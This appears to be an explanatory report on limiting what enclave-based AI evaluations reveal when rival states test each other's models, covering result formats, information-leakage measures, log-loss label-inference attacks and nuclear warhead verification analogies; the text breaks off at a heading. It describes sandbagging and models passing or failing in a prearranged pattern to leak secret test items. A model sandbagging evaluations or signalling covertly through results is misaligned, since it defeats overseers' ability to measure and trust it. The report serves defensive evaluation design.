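# Minimal-disclosure result formats for AI evaluations between rival states

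## The evaluation and its four possible results

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades the responses and reports a result. A minimal-disclosure result format is a rule, fixed before the test, that limits the report to what its recipients need. Such rules matter most when two rival states test each other's models, because each test then involves one state's secret model and the other's secret questions. A sealed computer can protect both while the test runs, but it has to release some result, and any result that reflects the model's performance carries information about both.

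The testing state owns the secret questions, and the tested state owns the secret model. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state would take both roles in turn. An item is one question or task with its scoring rule.

### Why rivals would test each other's models

Suppose two states agree that neither will release a model that can carry out most of a cyberattack. Companies in each country train their models in their own data centres, and neither government has much reason to believe the other's account of its own tests, so the obvious check is for each to test the other's model. Governments already want something similar in less adversarial settings. In October 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, called for independent testing, arguing that governments need to be able to trust systems from other countries when they use them in critical sectors, according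 to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

Access is hard to arrange even between allies, and rivals would start with much less of it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until a US review. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The institute tested other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements with the developers.

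A testing state also has reason to write its own questions and keep them secret. The data company Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test, DualChem, with a US government centre for AI standards. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy head Max Fenkell says that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing well on the familiar questions without being better at the subject. The problem may be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey of 31 language models as strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of them.

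In ordinary benchmarking, leaked test items push scores up because developers want high scores. Under an agreement that restricts dangerous capabilities, the tested state wants a low score instead. If it learned the items, it could train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. This would be sandbagging, which means that a model performs below its real ability during a test.

### What each side hides and needs

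The tested state's best-known secret is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list other things a model owner may want to keep from an outside evaluator: the architecture, the training methods and data, the exact version under test, the procedures for spending extra computing power on each answer, and the safeguards. They have companies in mind, but a rival government would be interested in nearly all of these. A state would probably also want to hide the model's abilities, which the evaluation is meant to measure.

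The testing state hides its questions for the two reasons that Bucknall and colleagues give. A model owner who sees them may train on them, and questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may be dangerous to share. Evaluators may want to hide their grading methods too. Between states, weapons questions also reveal what the testing state knows and which abilities it fears.

Bucknall and colleagues define the resulting conflict with sets. Let *P* be the information that a party wants to keep private and *R* the information that it requires from the other party for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when one party requires information that the other wants to keep private. If this happens in both directions, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. With M for the model owner and E for the evaluator, this means that both *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub>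 have at least one member. "Information" here covers facts, access to models and datasets, and assurances, for instance that a reported result is accurate.

Under this definition, the tested state must reveal something it would prefer to keep secret, because the testing state needs to know, at the very least, whether the model has the dangerous capability. No technology can avoid that disclosure, but the parties can reduce the information the evaluation requires. To compare two tests, for example, an evaluator needs to know whether they involved the same version of a model. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an arbitrary ID would show this without describing the version. An evaluator who wants to measure the upper limit of a model's ability also needs a version without safeguards, but that version can run in a sealed environment without the evaluator holding it. The result format similarly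 limits what the evaluator learns about the model's performance.

### What an enclave guarantees

An enclave is a hardware-protected computing environment that runs agreed code on secret inputs and releases only agreed outputs. Trask and colleagues describe two guarantees. Privacy means that the operator of the machine cannot read the data on it, because the chip encrypts everything it holds in memory with a key that no software can extract. Veracity means that the operator cannot swap the program for another. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, and each party checks this fingerprint against the expected one before sending anything in, which is called remote attestation. Together the guarantees ensure that the result comes from the agreed program and that nothing else leaves. The agreed program may still print anything from one word to the whole record of the test,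 and in either case the enclave protects the secrets only until the result comes out.

The millionaires' problem, a standard example from cryptography, illustrates the gap. Two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They send both figures to an enclave, which compares them, announces who has more and deletes everything. If one of them has $5 million and hears that she is the poorer, she learns that the other has more than $5 million. The enclave worked as intended, but the result still revealed something about the other's balance. It also revealed something different to each of them, since each already knew a different balance.

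Engineers who use enclaves for other purposes protect the output separately. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that uses an enclave to sort transcripts from a voice-recording app. The system then releases differentially private counts, which are totals with enough random noise added to hide any one user's contribution.

Real enclaves also have faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in one deployed system, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the software's fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added code that the fingerprint did not cover. Fixing such faults makes enclaves more reliable, but the parties still have to decide what information to let out.

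### The running example

This report uses one numerical example to compare formats. The testing state owns 200 secret test items, and the tested state's model answers each with about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One evaluation therefore produces about 400,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. Code inside the enclave marks each response as a pass or a fail.

The agreement between the two states sets a red line of 40 passes, or 20% of the items. The states treat the capability as present in any model that passes at least 40 items. They may hold up to twelve evaluations a year. Both know the number of items, the red line and the timetable, but the items and the model stay secret.

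The enclave could release the result of such an evaluation in four formats. The table shows them for a model that passes 57 items.

| Format | Content | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The full record of prompts and model responses | 200 prompts and about 400,000 tokens of responses |
| Per-item scores | The list of items passed and items failed | Item 1 pass, item 2 fail, and so on to item 200 |
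| Aggregate score | The number or share of items passed | 57 of 200, or 28.5% |
| Threshold verdict | Whether the aggregate score reached the red line | Over the line |

### Why a coarser format never reveals more

Each format in the table follows from the one before it by a simple calculation. Someone who has the transcript can apply the scoring rules and obtain the per-item scores. Write *s*<sub>i</sub> = 1 if the model passes item *i* and *s*<sub>i</sub> = 0 if it fails. The aggregate score is the sum

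*K* = *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>200</sub>,

and the threshold verdict is "over the line" if *K* ≥ 40 and "under the line" otherwise.

A government that holds the aggregate score of 57 can compare it with 40 and work out the verdict, so it would learn nothing more from being told the verdict. The same reasoning applies to the other steps. A calculation on a result cannot add information about the secrets behind it, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. Each step also discards information that cannot be recovered from its output. "Over the line" fits every score from 40 to 200, and a score of 57 fits an enormous number of different pass/fail lists.

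The ordering holds only if each coarser result can be calculated from the finer one without using any other secret. A secret scoring rule can violate this condition. Suppose the items are multiple-choice questions and the tested state receives a transcript without the answer key. It can read every question and every answer its model gave, but it does not know which answers the testing state counts as correct, so per-item scores would reveal part of the key. In the running example, the transcript therefore includes the scoring rule for each item, and the ordering holds. The tested state must also know the red line for the same reason. If the testing state kept the number 40 secret, a verdict would give the tested state a clue to where the line lay, even if it already had the score.

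The ranking concerns only disclosure. Evaluators are usually inclined to disclose more. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from a network of evaluation bodies on a Canadian government site, advises them to share enough for others to understand and trust a result.

### Bands, topics and separate recipients

Negotiators could also choose an intermediate format, such as score bands, which report only the range in which the aggregate score falls. If the bands were 0–19, 20–39, 40–79 and 80–200, the recipient would learn that a model with 57 passes is in the 40–79 range, and could derive the verdict because one band begins exactly at the red line of 40. The verdict cannot always be derived if a band spans the red line. With bands of 0–24, 25–49 and 50–200, a model with 30 passes and a model with 45 would fall in the same band but on different sides of the line. Neither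 the band nor the verdict would then determine the other, so releasing both would reveal more than releasing either alone.

Scores by topic are more detailed than an aggregate score and less detailed than per-item scores. The testing state might divide its 200 items into four topics of 50 and report 31, 12, 9 and 5 passes, which add up to 57. Readers can then see where the model is strong, but the tested state can also learn from the topic names what the test covers. The enclave could label the topics A to D instead, though this would make the scores less useful. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind a safety benchmark called AILuminate, publishes both an overall grade and a grade for each type of hazard. It can do this safely because the hazard types are public and only some of the prompts are secret.

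The parties can also agree on different results for different recipients. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a testing programme that works this way, using data that the models' developers have not seen. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that organisations supplying data learn how leading models perform on it, while organisations supplying models learn how their own perform across several fields and compared with others. Two states could do the same, for example by giving the tested state an aggregate score and the testing state a verdict. Each government would have to assume that its rival will combine the official result with any other information it obtains, including what the government itself chooses to publish.

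### What a recipient learns depends on what it knows

An evaluation result depends on both the model and the items it was tested on, so a recipient who knows one learns about the other.

The tested state can run its model on thousands of its own questions and learn fairly exactly what the model can and cannot do. If the enclave then reports 190 passes out of 200, the tested state can conclude that the testing state's items are easy for this model or lie in fields where the model is strong. A transcript would reveal the items themselves. The testing state wrote the items with some idea of what each would prove, so per-item scores show it which tasks the tested state's model can do, and a transcript would also show how the model does them.

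The same result can therefore reveal much more to one state than to the other. With per-item scores, for example, the testing state knows which task each pass or fail refers to, while the tested state sees only 200 numbered results. If the numbering is arbitrary and the list appears only once, the tested state learns little beyond the total from an honest list. It learns more if the next evaluation uses the same item numbers for a different model. An outsider who knows neither the model nor the items learns least, though "over the line" may still matter a great deal to them politically.

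### What the 2024 trial released

Enclave evaluations have been tried on a small scale, so far between companies and friendly evaluators. The first trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, involved Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's confidential data. A researcher wrote the test code against mock versions of both, the two organisations reviewed and approved it, and the enclave ran it. With everyone on one call, this took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people talking and approving took most of the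 rest.

Only the researcher who had started the evaluation received the result. The code just ran the model, and Trask and colleagues mention no grading step, so the output was closest to the transcript of five responses in the running example. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which hardly mattered for GPT-2 but would be a serious disclosure for a secret model, whatever the format of the result.

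### What the 2026 pilots released

Two years later, evaluators used the enclave with real secrets. On 27 August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast commercial model from Google, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026. It used prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed. The other, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, used a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

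Both sides had to approve all code before the enclave would run it. Because the code may itself contain trade secrets, Trask and colleagues let a party black out portions of it, provided that those portions call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. When the parties submit the code, they also decide whether one or both of them will receive the result.

The published accounts differ on what the result was. A diagram in the paper by Trask and colleagues shows the evaluator receiving aggregate metrics, but their description of the AVERI experiment has AVERI decrypting the outputs and its staff judging them, a much fuller release. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) settles the question using AVERI's own pilot report. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the outputs, so the diagram presumably shows the general design, not this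 run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report that was apparently mostly qualitative, with some small-scale figures. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. The public got a description of the method, but nobody published a safety score. For the Singapore run, Trask and colleagues give the topic of the prompts but not the form of the result.

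Rival states could hardly divide the results this way. The testing state would take home everything the model wrote, while the tested state would get a summary that its rival's staff had written outside the enclave, where no agreed code limited what it included or omitted. AVERI uses this method because its human graders have to read the responses. If only a score or a verdict is to leave the enclave, code that both sides have approved has to do the grading inside it. MLCommons grades AILuminate responses automatically with a set of specially tuned models, but two rivals might not be able to agree on such a grader.

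Trask and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of its design. Rebuilding Gemini entirely from open-source components would have been too much work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders cannot reproduce the enclave's operating system builds because each one uses private signing keys. Google's own services also sign and verify the attestation report. The privacy guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against a user, but in the pilot the same company owned the cloud and the model. AVERI could accept that, but a government testing a rival's model on the rival's cloud could not.

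The uninspected code also matters to the choice of format. In the pilot, Google's code handled AVERI's prompts, but the output went only to AVERI, so Google had no direct way to get the prompts back from it. This protection disappears when both states receive the result. The tested state's code has to read the items for the model to answer them. If the testing state cannot inspect that code, the code might make the model pass and fail in a prearranged pattern that reveals part of what the items contain. A list of 200 passes and fails could carry a short message this way, while a threshold verdict could carry only a single yes or no.

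## How many bits one result gives away

The number of different results that a format allows limits how much it can reveal. If only two results are possible, the recipient can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. Four possible results allow two bits, and eight allow three. A format's capacity is the most bits it can carry, or the base-2 logarithm of the number *n* of different results it allows:

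*C* = log<sub>2</sub> *n*.

The number of bits one result gives away depends only on the agreed list of possible results, so two governments can calculate it without knowing anything about the model or the test items.

### Capacity of the four formats

The threshold verdict has two possible results, so it can reveal at most 1 bit. The aggregate score can be any whole number from 0 to 200, so it can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 201, or about 7.65 bits. The per-item scores can form 2<sup>200</sup> different lists, so they can reveal at most 200 bits.

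If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>), each token in the transcript can carry at most 17 bits, and 200 responses of 2,000 tokens can carry at most 200 × 2,000 × 17 = 6.8 million bits. The transcript also reveals the prompts and scoring rules to the tested state, which does not know them beforehand.

Grading the responses inside the enclave and releasing per-item scores instead of the responses gives the largest drop, removing more than 99.99% of the bits a result can carry. Replacing those scores with a total removes 96% of what is left.

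The count has to include everything the recipient can observe. If the enclave can also report that a test failed to run, the verdict has three possible results and can reveal up to 1.58 bits. If the secrets affect when the result appears, the count has to include the timing too.

### What a result reveals on average

A recipient can usually predict a result to some extent, and so on average learns less than the capacity. A result that the recipient expected with probability *p* carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a result that was already certain carries none. The average number of bits over all possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the Shannon entropy, *H*.

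Shannon mutual information is the average fall in the recipient's uncertainty about a secret *X* once it sees a result *Y*:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

The last term is the uncertainty that remains. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, points out that if the secrets fully determine the result, the mutual information equals the entropy of the result, *H*(*Y*). If the model picks its words partly at random, some of that entropy comes from chance and carries no information about the secrets. Capacity is the worst case, which Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi (2010), in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow*, describe as the highest mutual information over all possible probability distributions over the secret.

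Suppose a recipient thinks the model has a 20% chance of passing each item, independently of the others. One item's result then carries 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub> 5 + 0.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 1.25 = 0.72 bits on average, and the results for 200 items carry about 144 bits. The aggregate score carries about 4.55 bits, because the recipient already expects a score near 40 and has a more than 90% chance of seeing one between 30 and 50. After learning the score, the recipient would still need about 140 more bits to know which items the model passed.

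The number of bits a verdict carries depends heavily on how close the model is to the red line. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 20% has a 53% chance of reaching 40 passes, so its verdict carries almost a full bit. If the recipient thinks an "over the line" verdict is only 5% likely, the verdict carries just 0.29 bits on average.

| Format | Capacity (bits) | Average information (bits) | Assumption behind the average |
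|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | About 6.8 million, responses only | No single figure | Depends on how predictable the text is |
| Per-item scores | 200 | About 144 | 20% chance of a pass on each item, independently |
| Aggregate score | 7.65 | About 4.55 | The same |
| Threshold verdict | 1 | 0.29 | 5% chance of "over the line" |

Real items are seldom independent. A model that can solve one problem in network security can probably solve similar ones, so the list of passes is more predictable and carries fewer than 144 bits on average. The aggregate score may carry more than 4.55 bits, because passes that come in groups spread the possible scores more widely. A recipient who considered every score from 0 to 200 equally likely would learn the maximum of 7.65 bits.

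The averages also assume the model answers honestly. A model that passes or fails according to a prearranged code can use the full capacity, so a government worried about hidden messages should plan for that capacity rather than the average.

Even for an honest model, the two verdicts can carry very different amounts of information, which the average does not show. If the chance of "over the line" is 5%, "under the line" carries 0.07 bits and "over the line" carries log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.05), or 4.3 bits, almost as much as the aggregate score carries on average. The one-bit capacity still holds, because it limits the average over all verdicts, not the information in each one. But a government that expects its next model to cross the line should consider the 4.3 bits, because its rival will probably receive the more informative verdict.

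### The chance of guessing a secret

Smith argues that mutual information is a poor guide to security when an attacker needs only one correct guess. His alternative starts from the probability that the attacker guesses the secret in one try, which he calls its vulnerability, *V*. Min-entropy leakage is the gain in this probability, expressed in bits:

leakage = log<sub>2</sub>(*V* after the result / *V* before the result).

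If a result doubles the chance of a correct guess, for example, it leaks one bit.

Smith compares two programs to show why the choice of leakage measure matters, and *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) gives a version with a 64-bit secret number. The first program prints the whole number if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. By mutual information, the second leaks slightly more, at 9 bits against about 8.2. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can guess the number correctly more than one time in eight, while the second program's output leaves a chance of 1 in 2<sup>55</sup>. Min-entropy leakage reverses the ranking, with about 61 bits for the first program and 9 for the second.

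The average disclosure per model can understate how much an evaluation agreement reveals about some models. If an agreement released the full transcript for one model in eight and only a verdict for the rest, the average would be about an eighth of a transcript per model.

Smith also applies his measure to an election, where the arithmetic is the same as for the aggregate score. Each voter chooses between two candidates with equal probability, and the public learns only the total. With six voters, an outsider's chance of guessing every vote rises from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64. With 200 test items, each equally likely to pass or fail, publishing the total makes a correct guess at the whole list 201 times as likely, a leakage of 7.65 bits. The chance is still negligible, at 201 in 2<sup>200</sup>.

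The leakage equals the capacity here because every list was equally likely, and it can never exceed the capacity. The attacker has one best guess for each possible result, and none of those guesses was more probable beforehand than the best blind guess, so a format with *n* possible results can make a correct guess at most *n* times as likely.

The leakage can also be much lower. If each item has a 20% chance of a pass, the best blind guess is that the model fails every item, and the probability that this is correct is about 1 in 2<sup>64</sup>. Learning the total makes a correct guess only a third more likely, so the leakage is 0.42 bits. Many different lists of passes and fails share a typical total of around 40, so a guess is still very unlikely to be right. Nearly all the gain comes from totals of one, two or three passes, which are themselves very unlikely.

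These figures apply to guessing the whole list. If the secret is instead whether the model is above the threshold, the same total reveals it with certainty. The parties therefore have to specify the secret before they can calculate its min-entropy leakage.

Even then, one number cannot describe every threat. Smith compares his first program, which occasionally reveals the whole secret, with another that always reveals all but the last three bits. Both have almost the same min-entropy leakage. An attacker with several guesses would do better against the second program. If a wrong guess set off an alarm, the first might be more dangerous, because the attacker would know when it had the answer.

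### What the recipient expected beforehand

Nuclear inspectors face a related problem when they must confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a measure of what the inspector learns. They object that mutual information assumes the inspector's expectations already match the true distribution of warhead designs, in which case the owner would have little left to hide. Measuring learning by the fall in entropy is also flawed, because entropy falls even when the inspector becomes more certain of a wrong answer.

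Their measure instead asks how much closer the inspector's beliefs come to the truth. They calculate the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub>(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects *q* when outcomes actually follow *p*. It is zero if *p* and *q* match and positive otherwise.

Let Θ be the warhead's properties and *X* the measured data. Let *p*<sub>true</sub> be the true probabilities and *p*<sub>0</sub> the inspector's expectations. Averaged over many warheads and measurements,

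expected learning = *I*(Θ;*X*) + *D*(*p*<sub>true</sub>(*X*)‖*p*<sub>0</sub>(*X*)).

Macdonald and Kemp call the first term natural learning. It is the mutual information under the true probabilities, which the owner can calculate because it knows its own warheads and how the measurement works. The second term, corrective learning, comes from results that differ from what the inspector expected. The owner can only guess at those expectations, so it can't calculate this term. Because the corrective term is a divergence, it is never negative, so natural learning is a lower bound on what the inspector learns on average. There is no general upper bound, because the corrective term is infinite if a result occurs that the inspector had ruled out.

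The second term can be large even for a threshold verdict. Suppose half of a state's new models cross the red line, but its rival expects only 5% to do so. Natural learning is 1 bit per verdict and corrective learning is about 1.2 bits, so the rival learns about 2.2 bits on average. A badly informed rival can learn more than the format's one-bit capacity because that capacity limits only the mutual information.

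The lower bound may not help when the secret is a single value. Macdonald and Kemp consider an inspector who wants to know the average and spread of a property across a whole class of warheads. The average and spread each have one true value, which the owner knows, so natural learning is zero and everything the inspector learns is corrective. Likewise, if a state already knows that its model is over the threshold, natural learning from the verdict is zero. If the rival gave that outcome a 5% chance, the corrective term is 4.3 bits, the same surprise as before.

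Macdonald and Kemp tested their measure on 10,000 simulated warheads with one hidden property each. A simulated inspector took up to 100 noisy measurements of each warhead and updated its estimate of the property. The new measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the estimate's accuracy, compared with 0.45 for the fall in entropy. Both measures followed the error closely on average, but they differed in individual cases. In a second simulation, a secret key scrambled the data and the inspector's estimates settled on the wrong value. The entropy measure kept showing progress, while the new measure fell in almost every case.

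The simulations used one property and artificial noise, so they give little evidence of how large the gap would be elsewhere. But the second one shows that the lower bound holds only if the inspector understands how the data arise. Otherwise the formula has a third term, which reduces how much the inspector learns. A testing state would make this kind of mistake if it took a sandbagging model's failures as genuine.

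Natural learning is also harder to calculate for AI evaluations than for warhead inspections. Neither state knows both the model and the test items, so each could only estimate natural learning, for instance by running the evaluation on its own items or models.

Before the idea of measuring beliefs against the truth was used for warheads, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider applied it in *Belief in Information Flow* to computer programs whose attackers may hold mistaken beliefs. Hamadou and colleagues illustrate the role of outside knowledge with a parliamentary vote. In their example, the number of votes against abolishing the minimum wage equals the number of Labour members, so an observer would reasonably assume that Labour cast them all. An observer who learns that exactly one Conservative voted against, and knows where each member stands between left and right, can name the most likely rebel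 in each party.

Similarly, a testing state that can rank its items from easiest to hardest may guess from an aggregate score of 57 passes that the model solved the 57 easiest. If the ranking predicted the model's performance perfectly, the score would reveal the result on every item. The score would still carry no more than 7.65 bits, because the rest of the information would come from the testing state's knowledge of the items.

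### One decisive bit against a thousand trivial ones

The number of bits a result reveals depends on how many possibilities it separates, whether or not the differences matter. Suppose a transcript reveals a thousand bits about a model's punctuation, while a verdict reveals that the model can carry out most of a cyberattack. The transcript reveals far more bits, but a rival government would have little use for them. The verdict might lead that government to demand a halt to the model's release.

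*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a more flexible measure called g-leakage. A gain function, *g*, sets what each guess is worth to the attacker for each possible secret. The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the result raises the attacker's expected gain. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exactly correct guess has value.

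Suppose the testing state must treat a model as either dangerous or harmless, and it thinks the chance of danger is 5%. It gains 19 points for correctly identifying a dangerous model and 1 for correctly clearing a harmless one. Without a test, either choice has an expected value of 0.95 points. A reliable verdict raises this to 0.05 × 19 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.9 points. Because the expected value doubles, the verdict's g-leakage is one bit, although its mutual information is only 0.29 bits. The thousand bits about punctuation do not change the decision, so their g-leakage is zero.

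Rivals would choose different points, however. Macdonald and Kemp likewise suggest that a warhead owner give each property a weight and add up the weighted losses. They expect the owner to keep its weights secret because the weights would reveal what it most wants to protect. Governments could therefore negotiate capacity openly, but each would have to judge privately how much harm disclosing a given bit would do.

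### A score with many decimals

A single aggregate score, reported to enough digits, can encode an entire answer key. The clearest example is log-loss, a common score in machine-learning competitions. For each yes-or-no question, a participant submits a probability that the answer is yes. The score is the average of ln(1/*q*<sub>i</sub>), where *q*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the participant gave to the correct answer to question *i*. Lower scores are better.

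A participant who wants to learn the answers can submit probabilities designed to produce a different score for every possible answer key. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) showed that one such score can reveal every answer. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler version, in which the participant assigns a different prime number *p*<sub>i</sub> to each question and submits the probability *p*<sub>i</sub>/(1 + *p*<sub>i</sub>).

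With five questions and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the participant's probabilities for "yes" are 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. If the correct answers are no, yes, yes, no and yes, the participant gave them probabilities of 1/3, 3/4, 5/6, 1/8 and 11/12, whose product is 165/6,912. The log-loss is therefore (1/5) × ln(6,912/165), or about 0.7470.

The participant can reverse the calculation. It chose the primes, so it knows the denominator is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. It uses the exact score to recover the numerator, 165. The only way to write 165 as a product of primes is 3 × 5 × 11. Without answering any question seriously, the participant has learned that the answers to questions two, three and five are yes and the others are no.

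The attack works only if the participant knows how many questions there are and can choose its prediction for each one. The organiser must also score all of them and report the result precisely enough. The participant does not need to read the questions, though a list of answers is of little use without them. Some competitions hide the questions and accept only a model. For these, *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network designed to carry out the attack while looking harmless.

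Rounding limits the attack by reducing the number of different scores. In the example, the score fits only one of the 32 possible answer keys when rounded to 0.75, but three when rounded to 0.7. A score with *d* digits can take at most 10<sup>*d*</sup> values, so three digits can carry just under 10 bits. A test with 200 yes-or-no answers has 2<sup>200</sup> possible keys, so one score would need at least 61 digits to identify the right one.

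Experiments with standard computer arithmetic, which keeps about 15 digits, show the same limit. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, the attack used a single score to recover every label in all 10,000 random lists of up to ten labels. It failed completely on lists of more than 47 labels. On four real datasets of 306 to 25,000 items, it recovered between 26% and 49% of the labels from one score, no better than tossing a coin.

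A participant can still use a rounded score to learn a few answers of its choice. It submits a probability of 1/2 for all the remaining questions, so those questions contribute the same known amount whatever their answers are. In principle, a three-digit score could then reveal up to nine answers exactly, and further scores could reveal more.

Fixing the number of decimal places may also be too weak a rule. Log-loss has no upper limit, so predictions extremely close to 0 or 1 can move the information into the digits before the decimal point. A similar method defeats random noise of a known maximum size by choosing predictions whose possible scores differ by more than twice that maximum. The method requires enormous numbers, which limits it under standard arithmetic. One score still revealed lists of 12 labels with noise of up to 0.01, but at most six labels with noise of up to 1. An agreement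 would be safer if it specified every score that the enclave may report.

The aggregate score in the running example already has such a list. A model with 57 passes scores 28.5%, and printing this as 28.5000000% reveals nothing more because only 201 scores are possible. Unequal weights would remove that protection. If four items were worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, a total of 13 could only mean that the model passed the items worth 1, 4 and 8. A testing state might have good reason to give harder items more points, but anyone who knew the weights could work out individual results from the total. The parties would have to round a weighted score to a short list of values, or count every item equally.

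## Pass/fail results in arms inspections

Rival states have faced a similar choice over nuclear warheads, because inspectors would have to identify a warhead without learning its design. Since the late 1980s, weapons laboratories have developed equipment that takes a detailed measurement but releases only a pass or a fail, the same format as a threshold verdict.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow have avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, and counting warheads by the vehicles that carry them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) lists inspections, satellite images and telemetry (the data a missile transmits during a test flight) among the means of checking. If a treaty limited the warheads themselves, inspectors would need to examine individual warheads, because a state could otherwise dismantle fakes and keep its real weapons in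 reserve. Macdonald and Kemp write that fear of leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

### Attribute checks

An information barrier is equipment that measures something secret, keeps the detailed measurement inside, and shows the inspector only an agreed simple result. In a typical design, a detector picks up radiation from a closed container, a computer analyses it, and a green or red light shows the outcome.

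An attribute check uses a barrier to test whether an object has the properties that a warhead should have. Yan and Glaser review the main examples in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. One came out of the Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on inspection methods from 1996 to 2002. Russian scientists, with support from two American laboratories, designed a system called AVNG to check whether an object contains plutonium, whether it contains more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material. The system gives a yes-or-no answer to each, so its results can carry at most three bits of information. The scientists finished it years after the initiative ended and demonstrated it to a Russian and American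 audience in Sarov, Russia, in June 2009.

Other systems check more attributes. In August 2000, American experts showed a Russian delegation a system at Los Alamos that checked six, including the age and symmetry of the plutonium. A Chinese institute completed a system with similar functions in 2011.

A fixed threshold limits leakage, but it also lets a cheating state work out how much it can safely hide. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), point out that the host, the state that owns the objects, then knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. The United States has declassified the statement that 4 kilograms of plutonium would hypothetically be enough for one nuclear explosive. If a component contained that much, its owner could remove almost half and still pass a 2-kilogram test. The red line in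 the running example has the same effect. A tested state that expects its model to pass 60 items knows it needs to hide only 21 of those passes.

An object could also have every attribute on the list without being a warhead. A longer list would make this less likely, but the list may itself be sensitive. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) notes that this is because the attributes have to describe real warheads. Yan and Glaser find broad agreement on basic attributes, such as the presence of plutonium, but no consensus on exact thresholds.

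### Template checks

A template check compares an object with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. The equipment records a radiation fingerprint of each and reports whether they match, so the parties don't have to agree on what defines a warhead. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories whose fingerprints consist of only 16 numbers, each for one band of gamma-ray energy. Pantex, an American weapons plant, had used the system's predecessor since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in closed containers.

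Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Templates suit a treaty that covers many warheads of one type, while attributes suit one that covers different types with similar features. But a template system has to store a secret reference fingerprint between inspections, whereas an attribute system doesn't, and the parties can test an attribute system on an unclassified object.

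Both kinds of check normally rely on electronics that either side might rig. The host worries that a hidden channel will leak the measurement, while the inspector worries that a hidden trapdoor will let a fake pass. An American team that built an attribute system between 2005 and 2008 tried to increase trust by buying commercial parts blind and selecting among them at random. Vavrek and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever satisfactorily prove that a barrier has no back doors.

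### The zero-knowledge protocol

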